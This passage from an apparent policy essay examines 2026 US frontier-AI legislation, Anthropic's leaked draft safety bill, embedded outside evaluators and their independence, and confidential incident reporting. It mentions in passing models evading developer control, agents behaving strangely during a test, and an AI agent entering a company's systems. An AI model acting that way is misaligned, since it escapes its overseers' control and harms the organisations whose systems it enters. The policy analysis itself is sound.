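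*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the July version would still have prevented states from passing new laws on frontier developers' transparency, audits and incident reports. That provision had also changed by December. Trahan's office has an interest in presenting the process as responsive, but anyone can check its account by comparing the successive texts.

### Anthropic's draft bill

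Anthropic was meanwhile showing lawmakers a confidential draft bill of its own, which Politico obtained and published on October 16. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the story. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

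Independent evaluators would register with Commerce and periodically examine developers and their models. Developers could pay them if the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of completing the assessment. Under that wording, an evaluator who saw the danger in the first week of a month-long assessment would not have to report it until the month was over.

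Anthropic confirmed that the draft was genuine and said it reflected proposals it had been publicly promoting since June. Critics objected to the legal wording, which had not been public. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably made it harder than it already was to stop the release of a dangerous model. In June, the government had needed only a letter to make Anthropic withdraw Fable. That experience gave Anthropic a fair reason to want a demanding legal test, though it also had a commercial reason.

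Four days after Politico's story, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company would rewrite part of the draft. The result was quick, but Anthropic would still decide the new wording.

This leak gave people a better chance to respond than the one that revealed Mythos in March. The March leak told them about a decision Anthropic had largely made. This time the bill was still a draft, its author was known, and the lawmakers reading it could reject it. Critics could quote a clause and ask the company to defend it. Companies and campaigners often send Congress draft bills in private, and Anthropic was entitled to do so. But this bill would have set the terms on which the government could stop Anthropic's own models, and outsiders could argue about it only because someone gave it to a reporter. Obernolte and Trahan had opened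 their June draft to the same kind of criticism by publishing it themselves.

### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic has been more open about its plan for embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access much like an employee's. In September, Amodei committed the company to the plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and called on governments to require it of other developers. The evaluators, from organisations such as METR, would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training processes as well as finished models.

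Anthropic's terms for outside evaluators are much better than those OpenAI gave its outside investigators in the summer. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the evaluators will stay permanently, have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, and publish their findings without the company's editorial control. OpenAI's investigators had six days and a list of agreed questions. An outside evaluator who was at OpenAI every day could have noticed in May that agents were behaving strangely and asked in June why the test was continuing.

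In November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. As of early December, the closest thing to a published finding was METR's work on Anthropic that month, which covered the acceleration of the company's research and its August risk report. It is unclear whether either assessment came from the embedded programme. Anthropic's cuts to the evidence in the first assessment also suggest that editorial freedom is limited, since a company that cannot change a report's conclusions can still weaken it by refusing to let the evidence be published.

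Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks who will pay the evaluators. He had seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He argues that evaluators who earn similar salaries from Anthropic investors would have a reason to go easy on the company, while those who earn a fifth as much would eventually apply to work there. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose misleading accounts the firm audited before both collapsed.

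The investigators at OpenAI avoided the first problem by working unpaid, but few people can do that permanently. The July FRONTIER text would let developers pay their yearly auditors, but would forbid any financial interest between the two and any payment that depends on the results. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the text would also have the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, report every year on whether the auditors were still independent. None of this would stop an auditor from hoping for a job with the developer. Barring auditors from joining the developer for a year or two afterward might help, but it would make good evaluators even harder to recruit.

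Anthropic can also end the arrangement, because no law requires it. Karpf quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who writes that METR "has no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion". Amodei had cited supervisors who work alongside bank staff as a precedent. Karpf replies that banks admit these supervisors because the government insists, and that the threat of heavy fines gives the supervisors influence. The evaluators have some protection, because removing them after such a public promise would embarrass Anthropic, but a statute would protect them more.

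Amodei seems to accept part of this criticism, since he lists embedded evaluators in his November essay among the things federal legislation should include. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, had already called for a law requiring independent monitors at every company. The SAFE AI draft would go further by making the evaluators government staff, whom developers would not pay and could not dismiss.

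Without waiting for Congress, the White House is pressing other developers to accept outside checks. Amodei writes that the White House's Accord on Super Intelligence advocated steps similar to Anthropic's across the industry. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. Auditors may visit only occasionally, so a company could meet that deadline and still have no auditor on site when it deploys a new model. The White House has also taken steps towards an incident-reporting hotline with China. Depending on what the two governments share, Chinese officials could hear of an American incident before the American public does.

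### Whether confidential disclosure is enough

One argument for telling officials first is that a company will describe a failure more fully to a reader who cannot publish it, and can hand over records that would help an attacker if published. Under the July FRONTIER text, auditors would see unredacted material that journalists would never get, and the developer could make auditors read it on its premises and restrict their notes.

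Companies can also report to the government faster than they can inform the public. A statement supporting a different House bill, quoted by PYMNTS, says reporting ensures that "the U.S. Government has the information needed to act quickly" when something goes wrong. A company can send an official a rough account while it is still investigating, but it will want its lawyers to check every sentence of a public one. OpenAI published a full technical report 36 days after its first statement on Hugging Face.

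Supporters of the FRONTIER Act add that disclosures should go to people who can interpret them. Policy Gradients, published by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, argues that licensed verifiers would bring expertise and capacity the government lacks. Commerce could then set the licensing criteria and intervene only against an imminent catastrophic risk. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argues that Congress should not simply pay CAISI to run the tests, because they do not exist yet. It adds that if a verifier found a model too dangerous to release, an attorney general could ask a court to block it. The court's power to stop a release, which worried readers of a public report lack, is the best argument for confidential disclosure.

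Telling the government instead of the public works only if officials are willing to act and know enough to do so. Karpf doubts they will be willing if the industry designs its own oversight, and he thinks independent monitors tend to serve the companies they monitor when a lot of money is involved and there is no government enforcement. In a September letter from ARI (2026), a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Common Cause told Senate leaders that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight" into what the companies' models could do. The coalition wanted mandatory independent audits before both internal and external deployment. Those audits would address much of Karpf's objection about enforcement, but people outside the government would still have to trust whoever read them.

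The government's record in 2026 gives them some reason for doubt. All three bills would place the regulator in Commerce, the department that shut down Fable without publishing its reasons. A regulator may also be reluctant to announce that a model it approved has caused an incident. The developer and the regulator would then both benefit from silence, and nobody else would have the report.

Officials may also be using the model themselves. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, a Brennan Center brief, Toh (2026) argues that safeguards must cover risky uses "behind closed doors" as well as public releases. Reports to Commerce would help with a company's private research, but much less with surveillance or military work, because the July FRONTIER text excludes the federal government's lawful activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. Someone worried about the purchased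 data that Anthropic and the Department of War argued over would learn nothing from those reports, and Commerce might learn nothing about it either.

The reasons for secrecy also weaken with time. A software flaw stops being sensitive once its owner has repaired it, and a company's first confused account of an accident matters less after the investigation. The July text allows for this in the case of a confidential release, since the developer must publish its report once it deploys the model openly. It sets no point at which incident reports must be published. Congress and the president would receive anonymised totals once a year, starting in 2028. A company whose systems an AI agent had entered could not tell from those totals whether they included its case.
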